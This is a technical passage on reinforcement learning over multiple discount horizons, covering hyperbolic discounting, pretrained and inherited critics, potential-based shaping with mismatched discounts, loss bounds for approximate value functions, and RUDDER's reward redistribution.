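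"Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons" describes an agent that discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), as many studies suggest people and animals do. The average of γᵏᵗ over all γ from 0 to 1 equals this weight, so a weighted sum of ordinary Q-values learned with different discount factors can approximate a hyperbolic Q-value. The agent beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 games. A second version, Multi-Rainbow, learned Q-values for the same ten discount factors but acted only on those for the largest, 0.99, and did about as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning the extra values rather than from acting on them. Researchers call such extra learning an auxiliary task.

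Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow on 39 of 60 games, lower on 18 and the same on three. Some differences were very large. In Seaquest, Multi-Rainbow scored 64,985 and Rainbow 11,792, while in Private Eye, Multi-Rainbow scored 889 and Rainbow 21,591. Each game had only three runs, so results for single games are unreliable. Because Multi-Rainbow chose actions using the values for its longest discount, the experiment shows that learning short-discount values can help a longer-horizon policy. It did not test whether learning long-discount values would change a short-horizon policy.

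They could do so if the shared features were too limited. Suppose a network reduces each of four actions to a single number, and training at a long discount has made that number equal to the action's long-range value. The output for γ = 0 then has to predict the next reward from that number alone, and its best straight-line fit is as follows:

| Action | Next reward | Shared number | Output for γ = 0 |
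|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.21 |

A policy that acts on the γ = 0 output picks D, which has the highest long-range value, although C has the highest next reward. The targets for that output included no long-range reward. The choice of D is an approximation error, caused by a feature that tracks long-range value and happens to correlate with next reward. If the network had a second feature for the next reward, the output would be exact and the policy would pick C.

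Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trained policies on short-horizon outputs of a shared network. This network was the critic, which used fixed-horizon TD with one output per horizon, and a separate network was the actor. When the critic learned only the outputs up to the chosen horizon H, the best H was usually below 1,024 steps. When it always learned all 1,024 outputs and the actor used output H, the full 1,024 was almost always among the best choices. Sharing features with long-horizon outputs thus removed the usual advantage of a shorter horizon. But the experiment measured total reward, which doesn't show whether a short-horizon output had begun to favour actions for their distant consequences.

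### Policies that choose among discounts

An agent can also become more far-sighted by switching to value estimates with a higher discount factor. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) built the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. Its value networks take an extra input, which is one of 32 pairings of a discount factor with a weight on novelty rewards. The discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999, giving effective horizons of 100 to 10,000 steps, and the higher ones are paired with weaker novelty rewards.

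Before each episode, a bandit algorithm picks the pair that the agent will act on. It tries several pairs and increasingly picks those that have led to high undiscounted game scores over the whole episode. In the corridor at d = 50, a γ = 0.9 policy would leave and score 0.3, while a γ = 0.99 policy would carry on and score 1, so the bandit would come to favour the second. Its objective covers the whole episode whichever discounts are available, and it learns from observed scores without bootstrapping.

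This choice matters in Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end and depends on the total time, including five seconds for each gate missed. An earlier agent, R2D2, beat the human score with γ fixed at 0.9999, but the same setting made it very unstable across the full set of games. Agent57 switched to a high discount soon after it began to learn Skiing, though it needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score. In Gravitar, Beam Rider and some other games, it switched from low discounts to high ones during training. These switches also reduced its novelty rewards, so they don't isolate the effect of the discount. A version of R2D2 whose bandit chose only the discount passed the human score on 54 games, compared with 52 for the same agent without the bandit.

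In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) keep a separate table of Q-values for each of several discounts from 0.5 to 1. A small network, called a gate, weights the tables differently in each state, and the policy acts on the weighted average. The tables share no parameters and each bootstraps only from its own values, so the high-discount values affect behaviour through the weighted average and not through the low-discount tables' updates.

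The agent trained on three grid tasks in a row, for 4,000 episodes each. In the last, it had to reach a reward of 36 before a deadline and then collect smaller rewards worth 4 in total. The best single discount for that task had an effective horizon of 128 steps. The agent learned to collect the large reward in all ten runs, but collected the small ones less consistently. In four runs the gate settled on one of the three best discounts, while in five it favoured worse ones. Samiei and colleagues note that the agent sometimes succeeded when an ordinary Sarsa learner with the gate's favoured discount did not, so the mixture did more than select a single horizon.

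It is hard to infer the horizon a task needs from the gate's weights. The gate learns by reducing an undiscounted TD error, and an exact table for γ = 1 would bring that error to zero on average on its own. Yet in the first task, gathering 40 scattered items, most of the weight went to discount factors of 0.97 and below, possibly because the tables for higher discount factors were inaccurate.

### A discounted critic with an undiscounted actor

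Most actor-critic programs combine two discounts in a less visible way. If the objective is the discounted return from the start of an episode, the correct policy update for the action at time t is

γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where Q uses the same γ. In practice, programmers usually keep the discount in Q and drop the factor γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 should have a weight of 0.0066 relative to the first action, but it gets a weight of 1.

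This makes late actions matter more in training without changing how heavily the rewards that follow each action are discounted. At γ = 0.9, the update still favours leaving at d = 50, whenever the learner gets there. If each state has its own policy parameters, the missing factor changes only how fast the policy learns in each state. If states share parameters, it also changes how training trades off one state against another.

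Tang and colleagues explain the practice by writing the undiscounted return (γ_L = 1) as a weighted sum of the short-discount values V_S over the states the policy visits. Changing the policy can raise this return by increasing V_S in those states or by shifting visits to states where V_S is higher. The usual update follows only the part of the gradient that increases V_S in the visited states, so it omits the credit an action would get for leading to good states beyond the critic's horizon. Zhang and colleagues also cite a proof by Nota and Thomas that the usual update is not the gradient of any fixed objective, and an example where it leads to a policy that is poor by both discounted and undiscounted standards.

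Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with and without γᵗ on 12 combinations of a simulated robot and a discount factor, with 30 runs each. PPO without γᵗ did better in eight, even when they scored it on the discounted return. They suspected that late steps helped by improving the network's features, and tested this with AuxPPO, which has two policy outputs on one shared network. The first output chooses the actions and learns with weight γᵗ. The second learns with the remaining weight, 1 − γᵗ, and never acts. Late steps can therefore influence behaviour almost only through the shared features. AuxPPO did better than PPO with γᵗ in all eight cases and roughly matched PPO without it in five.

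They then reversed the sign of every reward after the time when γᵗ falls below 0.05, about 59 steps at γ = 0.95. The policy could distinguish the two phases because its input included the time. Ordinary PPO now did much worse than the correct version in 10 of the 12 cases, because the late steps trained the acting policy directly. AuxPPO did about as well as the correct version. Its shared features also learned from the reversed rewards, but the output that chose the actions did not learn the late objective.

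Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing whether shared weights can make a short-horizon policy respond to distant rewards, but AuxPPO evaluates actions with the same discount for both outputs. A direct test would train one network at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, choose actions using only the γ = 0.9 output, and change a reward 50 steps away. It would then compare the policy's response with that of a network trained on the same data at γ = 0.9 alone. If the first policy responded more strongly, the shared weights would be responsible. None of these experiments made that comparison. The AuxPPO result suggests that the response would be small in a large enough network, since Zhang and colleagues attribute the separation between the two outputs partly to spare capacity. The network in the four-action example had no spare capacity, and its γ = 0 policy chose the action with the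 best long-range value.

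## Old value functions as starting estimates

A learner may train at γ = 0.99 and then continue at a lower discount, or on a new task, starting from its old estimates. New updates gradually replace those estimates. How much the old estimates matter depends on how long this takes and which of them are updated at all.

### How long an old estimate lasts

At γ = 0 the target is the next reward, so each visit to a table entry leaves a fraction 1 − α of its old estimate in place. With α = 0.1, the fraction left after n visits is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1% at the 44th visit. If the learner never tries an action, that action's old estimate never changes.

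When γ is above 0, the targets also contain old estimates, so the old errors fade more slowly. In the worst case, every estimate in a never-ending task is too high by the same amount. Each update then multiplies the error by 1 − α(1−γ), as it did for the single state that leads back to itself.

At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, a sweep that updates every estimate once removes 0.1% of the error, so reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes about 4,600 sweeps. A uniform error does not affect the choice of actions, because it raises all their values equally. But if two actions lead into separate parts of the task, and the old estimates are too high in one part and too low in the other, the error fades just as slowly and does affect the choice.

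At d = 50 in the corridor, a learner trained at γ = 0.99 values carrying on at 0.605 and leaving at 0.3. Suppose the discount then drops to γ′, but the data still come from full-length episodes. The old estimate for the next state is 1/0.99 times the current one, so the new target is γ′/0.99 times the current estimate. Each episode therefore multiplies the value of carrying on by 1 − α(1 − γ′/0.99). This continues until the effect of the exit arrives, hundreds of episodes later.

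| New discount | Sweeps until the worst-case error is below 1% | Episodes until the corridor learner prefers to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 459 | 77 |
| 0.99 | 4,603 | never, since carrying on is still better |

An estimate that is never updated can also keep affecting others. Suppose a fixed dataset never includes a certain action in some state, and that action's old value is 5. At γ = 0.9, the bootstrapped part of Q-learning's target for any step into that state is at least 4.5, however long training lasts. Sarsa's target would not include the untried action's value, and at γ = 0 no target includes a stored estimate.

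### Starting values and shaping rewards

An old value function can also enter training as an extra reward. For any function Φ of the state, called a potential, the matching shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding F to the ordinary reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that adding Φ to a learner's initial Q-values has the same effect without any extra reward.

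The proof compares two Q-learners that see the same experience. One starts from some table Q and receives r + F. The other starts from Q′, where Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s), and receives only r. The first learner's TD error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so γΦ(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) equals γ max Q′(s′, a′), and −Φ(s) − Q(s, a) equals −Q′(s, a). The expression therefore also equals the second learner's TD error, so both tables change by the same amount and the gap between them stays at Φ. The gap doesn't affect behaviour as long as the policy depends only on differences between the Q-values in a state, which is true of greedy policies and of the usual ways to add exploration. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa and to eligibility traces.

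*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions unrealistically strict, because the two learners must see the same samples. This requirement is less restrictive than it sounds when values are stored in a table, because the learners begin with the same action probabilities and their updates keep those probabilities equal, so any given training run is equally likely for both. In a neural network, an update to one state also changes the estimates for others, which distorts the initial offset, whereas a shaping reward keeps supplying Φ unchanged.

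A learner that starts with perfect state values still has to find the best actions. If every action in s starts at the optimal value V\*(s), the best action's estimate is already right, but the learner has to try the others to find out that their estimates are too high. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that, with shaping, learning is fastest if the initial estimates are slightly below the best action's value. Trying the best action once then raises its estimate above the others.

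When the learner switches to γ = 0, the shaping reward in the equivalence becomes −Φ(s), which is the same for every action in the state. Far-sighted state values, copied to all actions, therefore can't make a myopic learner favour the action with the best distant consequences. They affect only how much it explores. If the values are high, each action it tries gives less reward than estimated, so it tries another. If they are low, it may settle on the first action that gives any reward. An old Q table can make the learner favour actions with better distant consequences because it ranks the actions, as in the corridor. So can a shaping reward that keeps the old discount while the learner uses a smaller one, since that can change which actions are best.

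Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, tested both kinds of starting estimate with DQN. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and fetch a box, and received a reward only for finishing. A language model wrote a program with eight sub-skills, and the researchers replaced one or two of them with random actions before using the program to supply demonstrations and guide exploration. When the network learned its initial Q-values from the program's transitions, it began by imitating the program. Its return then fell to near zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps, and with one sub-skill replaced it recovered to only 0.4 to 0.7 by 2 million. When the network started with a state value copied to every action, it had no initial preference among actions. Its return didn't collapse, and in most tests with one sub-skill replaced it reached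 about 0.9 within 0.5 million steps.

The two versions also differed in their data and targets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using Q rather than V. Ordinary DQN learned almost nothing, but it lacked both the starting values and the program's help with exploration, so we can't tell from that comparison how much the starting values contributed.

### Pretrained critics on robots

In robot learning, developers often train a policy on demonstrations and then improve it by reinforcement learning. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, tested whether it helps to pretrain the critic on the same data. They used six simulated manipulation tasks and started from the same pretrained policy each time. The pretrained Q-function did little or no better than a randomly initialized one, and on several tasks it did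 worse. Where it sped up early learning, the advantage later disappeared.

Their main explanation is that the pretrained Q-function estimates returns under the old policy, while fine-tuning needs the values of a better one. To check, they trained a base policy to almost 100% success and its Q-function to convergence, then counted how often the Q-function rated a strong agent's actions above the base policy's. Its rankings still differed slightly from those of critics trained online, so the mismatch may not be the full explanation. Three ways of pushing the Q-function towards a better policy without new data did not help.

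A second problem is that a single policy takes very similar actions each time it visits a state. A critic trained on those actions learns how good the state is but hardly anything about other actions. Dong and colleagues therefore trained several policies on the same demonstrations and put rollouts from all of them into the replay buffer. This improved performance 1.26-fold on average over a pretrained Q-function, and using more policies generally improved results when the number of rollouts was held fixed. The study covers only off-policy methods, with three runs per setting.

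Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, did without the old critic. They trained the policy by imitation, then added a new critic and trained it on the old data in a warm-up lasting 0.5% of training before fine-tuning began. Across four algorithms and eight groups of manipulation tasks, this matched or beat the usual procedure. One algorithm gained most on a button puzzle, where success rose from under 40% to about 70%. On a 16-state grid built so that the old data gave misleading values, the inherited critic remained less accurate than the new one throughout fine-tuning. However, the usual procedure also uses the critic to train the policy before fine-tuning, so in the robot experiments the policies differed as well as the critics.

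In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) avoided that confound by keeping the policy frozen. The policy proposed several actions, and the robot carried out the one the critic rated highest. On new scenes and objects, the robot at first succeeded much more often with a critic pretrained on 64 picking tasks than with one that started from random weights. The gap closed after one round of data collection and training, and from then on the pretrained critic did worse. Korniak and colleagues suggest that the old network may have become less able to learn, but they didn't test this. A table doesn't have this problem, because its old entries fade at a fixed rate without a lasting effect.

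How the old critic was trained also matters. In *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025), Xiao, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one policy for a simulated running robot with four different critics. One came from offline training with a method that deliberately gives low values to actions outside its data. The others came from three stages of an online run, when the agents scored 12, 42 and 52, compared with 48 for the policy to be fine-tuned. All three online critics led to faster improvement and higher final scores than the offline one, although the weakest caused an initial drop. After 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, the offline critic still underestimated actions outside the old dataset. This would be expected if the policy avoids low-rated actions and so collects little data that could correct those values, but the finding that the underestimation persists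 comes from a single task.

### Protecting the old policy from a new critic

Xiao and colleagues found that a random critic gave poor learning signals and damaged the pretrained policy. Several established methods needed a pretrained critic and did very badly when given only the old policy. Xiao and colleagues instead kept the policy fixed at first and trained a new critic on fresh data from that policy, with some random actions mixed in. Without this stage, learning failed completely on the harder tasks.

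Other robot projects use the same remedy. *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026) freezes the policy and trains a new critic before fine-tuning begins. *ADEPT* (2026), on dexterous manipulation, updates only the critic for the first 20 epochs after imitation learning.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, kept the old critic and adapted it. They first trained a humanoid robot's controller to imitate human walking, then fine-tuned it to follow a wider range of steering commands. They were concerned that a random critic's noisy estimates would quickly erode the human-like gait, so they loaded the critic from the earlier training. That critic had learned the values of a different policy, the one that taught the controller, so they updated it for 5,000 iterations with the controller's policy fixed. The resulting controller kept its gait and worked on three kinds of robot. None of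 the paper's main ablations replaces the old critic with a new one given the same 5,000 iterations, so the benefit of the old weights themselves has been argued but not shown.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the randomly initialized critics that did well had access to data from the old policy. Dong and colleagues put the demonstrations in the replay buffer, and Li and colleagues used theirs for the warm-up. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) directly studied the effect of such data on agents that learn a small correction to a frozen policy. Without initial data from the frozen policy, the agent failed entirely on the hardest of three tasks. With 20,000 stored transitions, the critic's estimates quickly became accurate and stayed accurate. The data seem to provide most of what a learner needs from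 earlier training, so the old weights would add little.

Ma and colleagues also tried training the critic alone on those transitions before the correction started to learn, which never helped and often hurt. Their algorithm rewards randomness in the policy, and the untrained correction was almost deterministic, so the resulting penalty outweighed the task reward and pushed the values far below the true returns. Leaving out the randomness term during pretraining kept the values accurate, but the critic then had to learn a different objective when normal training began. Changing the discount causes the same problem, since estimates that are accurate for the old objective can be wrong for the new one.

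### Critics that start as reward models

Researchers often initialize a language model's critic with the weights of a reward model, a network trained to score complete responses. This is convenient because both networks map a text to a number. But a critic has to estimate the eventual reward from an unfinished response, and the reward model has had no training on those.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that initializing the value function from a reward model can ruin training on long mathematical reasoning. A reward model tends to give less complete text lower scores, so the initial values rise as the response goes on. This produces positive TD errors, which add up to advantages that are too high, especially for early tokens. Soon after training started, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell, although the reward depended only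 on the final answer.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to this bias towards early tokens. A bias that was the same for every possible next token would cancel on average, as an error in V(s) does. Presumably the bias is harmful because it differs between tokens, and those that make the text look closer to finished raise the score more, so the policy learns to stop early.

To fix this, they train the critic before the policy. They sample responses from the fixed initial policy and fit the critic to whole returns, without bootstrapping, until its error is low. After this, response length no longer collapsed. Combining this pretraining with separate λ values, 1 for the critic and a lower one for the policy, raised accuracy on AIME mathematics problems from 5.6% to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. Without the separate λ values, accuracy was 29.4%. Comparing that result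 with the 5.6% baseline doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the 29.4% run seems to have used λ = 1 throughout, while the baseline used 0.95. Accuracy also varied with the length of pretraining, from 20.6% after 50 steps to 30.1% after 100 and 25.1% after 150.

*VAPO* (2025) adopted the same pretraining. In *T1*, Yang and colleagues instead trained one terminal agent's policy and critic together for a preliminary epoch, then carried only the critic's weights into the main run. In another run, they started the critic without this preparation. Some developers start the critic from the policy's weights, as in a PPO comparison in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026). Such a critic inherits the policy's features but no earlier value estimates.

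The bias can be brief. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that a critic that starts as an ordinary reward model takes 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. When the critic was instead a reward model trained to give consistent scores throughout a response, the policy did about as well without any further critic training. In long reasoning, though, a short period of bad estimates is enough to change the policy, and the change can remain after the critic has recovered.

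### From a long horizon to a short one

None of these experiments shortened the discount, so this account of doing so is partly inference. In a table, old far-sighted values fade where the learner collects data and persist elsewhere. The old values also affect which data it collects. If they overrate an action under the shorter discount, the learner tries it and corrects the estimate, as the corridor learner does after 7 visits at γ = 0. But a greedy learner never tries an action that the old values underrate.

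For example, suppose action A gives 0.5 immediately but leads to later penalties, so its value at γ = 0.99 is −0.4. Action B gives 0.2 and ends the episode. After a switch to γ = 0, A is the better action, but a greedy learner keeps choosing B and never corrects its estimate for A. If the learner acts at random a tenth of the time, it tries A on one visit in twenty. A's estimate needs 11 tries to overtake B's, which takes about 220 visits. Until then, the learner avoids A because of later penalties that no longer affect its objective. Old values are thus more likely to keep a learner avoiding distant penalties than to keep it giving up immediate reward for later gains.

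In actor-critic training, the effect of an old value function depends on whether the critic estimates state values or Q-values. At γ = 0 the TD error is r − V(s), which doesn't include the value of the next state, so an old state-value critic adds noise to the policy's updates but no bias toward long-term reward, even on the first update. An old Q-critic still ranks actions by their long-term consequences, and a policy trained to raise its Q-values will keep favouring the highly ranked actions until the estimates have changed.

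The policy can keep its old behaviour for much longer than either critic. One example is a policy with a single adjustable preference between leaving the corridor for a reward of 0.3 and carrying on for no immediate reward, trained at γ = 0 with an exact critic and a learning rate of 0.1. If earlier training left a 10% chance of leaving, raising it to 50% takes about 440 visits when the average update is applied at each visit. If the chance was 0.1%, it takes about 34,000 visits, compared with 7 for the Q table, because the policy so rarely takes the action that would earn the reward.

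However, policies don't always keep old habits. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their walking controller only on the new steering task, it rapidly lost its human-like gait, but it kept the gait when half of the simulated environments continued to reward imitation. The gait faded because the new training covered the same movements and rewarded something else. Far-sighted habits should last longer when the new reward doesn't depend on them, or in situations the new training doesn't cover.

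Whatever remains of the old estimates and policy reflects distant rewards as they were during the earlier training. If someone raises a reward 50 steps away after the switch to γ = 0, the old estimates and policy may still steer the learner towards it, but no update will strengthen that tendency in response to the increase. Removing the reward won't end the tendency either, though the new short-horizon targets might happen to.

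## Old value functions as rewards or end-of-window values

New updates gradually replace an old value function that serves only as a starting estimate. Developers can also put it into the reward, so that every update includes it and it can guide the learner throughout training.

### Long-range choices at discount zero

Let h be a value function from some earlier source, such as a previous training run. A learner with discount 0 takes a step to s′ and receives the reward

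r + γh(s′)

Here γ is the discount of the long-range task. The learner's own discount is 0, so it tries to maximize only this number. Once an episode has ended, h is 0.

If h is the optimal value function V\*, the average reward for action a in state s is E[r + γV\*(s′)], which is Q\*(s, a). So in every state, the action with the highest average immediate reward is also the best action for the long-range task.

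In the corridor at d = 50, with γ = 0.99, carrying on gives an immediate 0 + 0.99 × 0.611 = 0.605, while leaving gives the side reward of 0.3, so the learner carries on. Without h, it would leave.

The learner does not bootstrap here, because h is not its own estimate. It also needs no extra episodes for value to propagate backward. At a learning rate of 0.1, each table entry is halfway to its final value after 7 visits, whatever its distance from the exit. Ordinary one-step TD took 507 episodes at d = 50.

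However, as with a permanently frozen target network, the learner responds only to the distant rewards that h already includes. If someone removes the exit reward but leaves h unchanged, the learner still passes up the 0.3 and walks 50 steps to an exit that no longer gives a reward.

### What errors in h can cost

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if h is within ε of V\* in every state, the learner's long-range return falls short of the best possible by at most

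2γε/(1−γ)

Let L be the learner's largest loss from any state. In the state where that loss occurs, let a be the best action and b the action the learner picks. The learner picks b because r + γh(s′) is at least as high for b as for a. But h may be too low by ε after a and too high by ε after b, so b can be worse than a by up to 2γε. Mistakes from the next state on can add at most γL to the loss. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound.

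At γ = 0.99 the bound is 198ε. In the corridor, the learner switches to leaving if h is more than 0.308 too low at the next state, and it then loses 0.305. For an error of that size the bound is 61, much larger than the actual loss because it allows for a mistake at every step, and the learner makes only one choice in the corridor.

Some tasks reach the bound. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) constructed one in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, with good states that give a reward of 0 and bad states that give −1. The learner can move to either kind from anywhere, so the true values are also 0 and −1. Suppose h is about −0.5 everywhere but slightly higher for bad states. The learner then moves to a bad state every time. At γ = 0.99 it loses 99 in discounted reward, which is 198 times the error of 0.5.

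Calculating ε requires V\*, but Singh and Yee point out that the one-step residuals of h give an upper limit. If the largest residual is δ, then ε is at most δ/(1−γ). The resulting limit on the loss is weak at long horizons. At γ = 0.99, a largest residual of 0.001 guarantees only that the loss is at most 19.8.

They also warn that a small loss in discounted return can hide a complete failure at the task. At γ = 0.9, the exit is worth only 0.005 from d = 50, so a policy that never reaches the exit loses almost no return.

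### Dividing foresight between the learner and h

A learner can also supply part of the long-range value itself. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the reward r + (1−λ)γh(s′) and a discount of λγ. The one-step target is then

r + γ[(1−λ)h(s′) + λV(s′)]

The value of the next state is a weighted average of the supplied function h and the learner's own estimate, with weight λ on the learner's estimate. Setting λ = 0 gives the discount-0 learner above, and λ = 1 gives ordinary TD. If h = V\*, the best policy is the same for every λ.

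Cheng and colleagues' published bound on the loss is fairly loose, but a line of their proof gives a tighter one, 2(1−λ)γε/(1−γ), assuming that the learner solves its short-horizon problem perfectly. This equals Singh and Yee's bound at λ = 0 and is zero at λ = 1. The table shows how the exit reward contributes to the value at d = 50 when γ = 0.99 and h is exact, and the bound when h has errors of up to ε.

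| λ | Learner's discount | Through the learner's own values | Through h | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.605 | 198ε |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | almost 0 | 0.605 | 99ε |
| 0.95 | 0.9405 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 9.9ε |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 2ε |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.605 | 0 | 0 |

The third column also shows how much the learned value at d = 50 would rise if the exit reward increased by one unit and h stayed the same. At λ = 0.95, the learned value includes the exit's full 0.605, but it would reflect less than a tenth of the change.

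An h that is far from V\* can still be useful. In a ten-state chain with γ = 0.9, Cheng and colleagues found that halving the learner's discount (λ = 0.5) with h = 0 produced a short-sighted policy. Using that policy's own value function as h didn't help. Using a random policy's value function helped, even though the random policy earns less from the starting state than the short-sighted one, because its values follow the same trend along the chain as the optimal values.

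The kind of error also matters. Cheng and colleagues call h "improvable" if, in every state, some action has an average r + γh(s′) at least as high as h(s). The true values of any policy, even a bad one, meet this condition. When h is improvable, they bound the loss of a discount-0 learner by γε, which is 0.99ε instead of 198ε. In Sun and colleagues' example, h is not improvable, because it is about −0.5 for a bad state from which the best r + γh(s′) is about −1.5.

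In experiments with simulated robots, Cheng and colleagues fitted h to whole returns from stored data and raised λ towards 1 during training, so that the learner relied less on h over time. This sped up learning on most tasks, though the gain was minor on one and the final policy may have been worse on another. Using the same kind of schedule to lower the discount, with h = 0, brought no improvement, so the shorter horizon alone doesn't explain the gain. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ at about 0.95, and performance dropped when λ was above 0.98.

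### A window with h at the end

Another way to rely less on h is to plan over k steps and use h only for what comes after them. The learner then maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏh(sₖ)

This looks like an n-step return, but h comes from outside and the learner chooses its actions to make the total over the whole window large. Sun and colleagues studied such windows as a link between reinforcement learning and imitation learning, with h estimated from an expert's demonstrations. The case k = 1 corresponds to AggreVaTe, an established imitation method that picks the action that looks best if the expert takes over afterwards.

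The argument behind Singh and Yee's bound also works for k steps at a time and gives a loss of at most 2γᵏε/(1−γᵏ). At γ = 0.99, this is 198ε for k = 1, 19ε for k = 10 and 3ε for k = 50. Sun and colleagues proved a bound of this form assuming that a single policy is best over the next k steps from every state. This assumption is strong because the best action may depend on how many steps are left in the window. A learner that carries out each k-step plan before making the next gets the same bound without this assumption.

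In the experiments, h was a rough value estimate learned by TD from demonstrations. On four simulated control tasks with continuous actions, the learner needed windows of about 20% to 30% of the episode to do well, and it learned very little with a one-step window (k = 1). A one-step learner can act on long-range value, but the accuracy of h limits how well it does so.

### Potential-based shaping and its discount

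Potential-based shaping adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the ordinary reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this leaves the best policies unchanged for a learner whose discount is the same γ that appears in F. The learner in the corridor above had a different discount, which is why adding a value function to its reward could reverse its choice.

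To see what happens otherwise, let the learner have discount g. Starting from state s, its discounted sum of shaping rewards is

−Φ(s) + (γ−g)[Φ(s₁) + gΦ(s₂) + g²Φ(s₃) + …]

When g = γ, only −Φ(s) remains. It doesn't depend on what the learner does from s, so it can't change which policy is best. When g is smaller than γ, the learner in effect receives an extra (γ−g)Φ(s′) at every step. With g = λγ and Φ = h, this is the term that Cheng and colleagues add to the reward.

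At d = 50 in the corridor, with Φ set to the optimal values for γ = 0.99, the two actions have these values:

| Learner's discount | Discount inside F | Leave | Carry on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no shaping | 0.3 | 0 | leave |
| 0 | 0 | −0.305 | −0.605 | leave |
| 0 | 0.99 | −0.305 | 0 | carry on |
| 0.99 | no shaping | 0.3 | 0.605 | carry on |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.305 | 0 | carry on |

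Shaping changes the choice only in the third row, where the discounts differ. The third and fifth rows have the same values because, with Φ = V\*, every later step along the best path has a shaped reward of 0. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, the value function of the modified problem is then zero everywhere, so a longer horizon adds no further value.

Even a small mismatch between γ and g can matter if Φ is large. Suppose Φ is X in one state and 0 everywhere else. Entering that state adds γX, and leaving it on the next step subtracts X, which a learner with discount g discounts to gX. The visit therefore adds a net (γ−g)X. With γ = 0.99, g = 0.98 and X = 100, the bonus is 1, equal to the whole exit reward.

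This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses the example to show that two rewards can produce the same behaviour at one discount but rank policies differently at another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this can happen even when the two discounts are close together.

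Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, describe shaping as shortening the "reward horizon", which is roughly the number of steps over which a learner has to add up rewards to find the best first action. In the corridor with d = 50, the reward horizon is 51 steps without shaping and one step with Φ = V\*. For their own simple algorithm, they proved that learning time can grow exponentially with the reward horizon but doesn't depend on the total number of states. The reward horizon is a property of the task and its rewards, so developers can shorten it without changing which distant consequences the best policy takes into account.

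### Moving a delayed reward to the step that earned it

RUDDER, the method whose learning time hardly changed with the delay in The Choice, replaces the original reward instead of adding to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider tasks with γ = 1 where all reward comes at the end, and spread that reward over the episode without changing its total. Their theorem says that the expected future reward is zero after every action exactly when each new reward is, on average, the difference between successive Q-values:

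Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Suppose a first action A leads to a final reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and B with probability 0.4. After redistribution, A gives 0.8 immediately. The learner later receives another 0.2 if it succeeds and −0.8 if it fails, so the total is still 1 or 0. The later reward averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. B gives 0.4 immediately, and its later reward also averages zero.

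To compare A and B, the learner only has to average the immediate reward for each. In later states, this average equals the Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state, so the subtraction doesn't affect the choice of action. A learner with discount 0 would therefore rank the actions the same way as a learner with discount 1.

RUDDER has to learn these differences. A network predicts the return from the sequence so far, and the change in its prediction from one step to the next becomes the reward. The network trains on completed episodes, so this part of the method needs no bootstrapping. Even if the predictions are wrong, the redistributed rewards have the same total, so the best policies stay the same for a learner that adds up rewards over the whole episode. The best policies may change for a discount-0 learner, because some of an action's effect may still arrive in later rewards.

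Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping can't make expected future rewards zero because it keeps the original reward. That is true of most potentials, but not if Φ is the exact value function of the current policy. The shaped rewards are then that function's TD errors, and future TD errors average zero.

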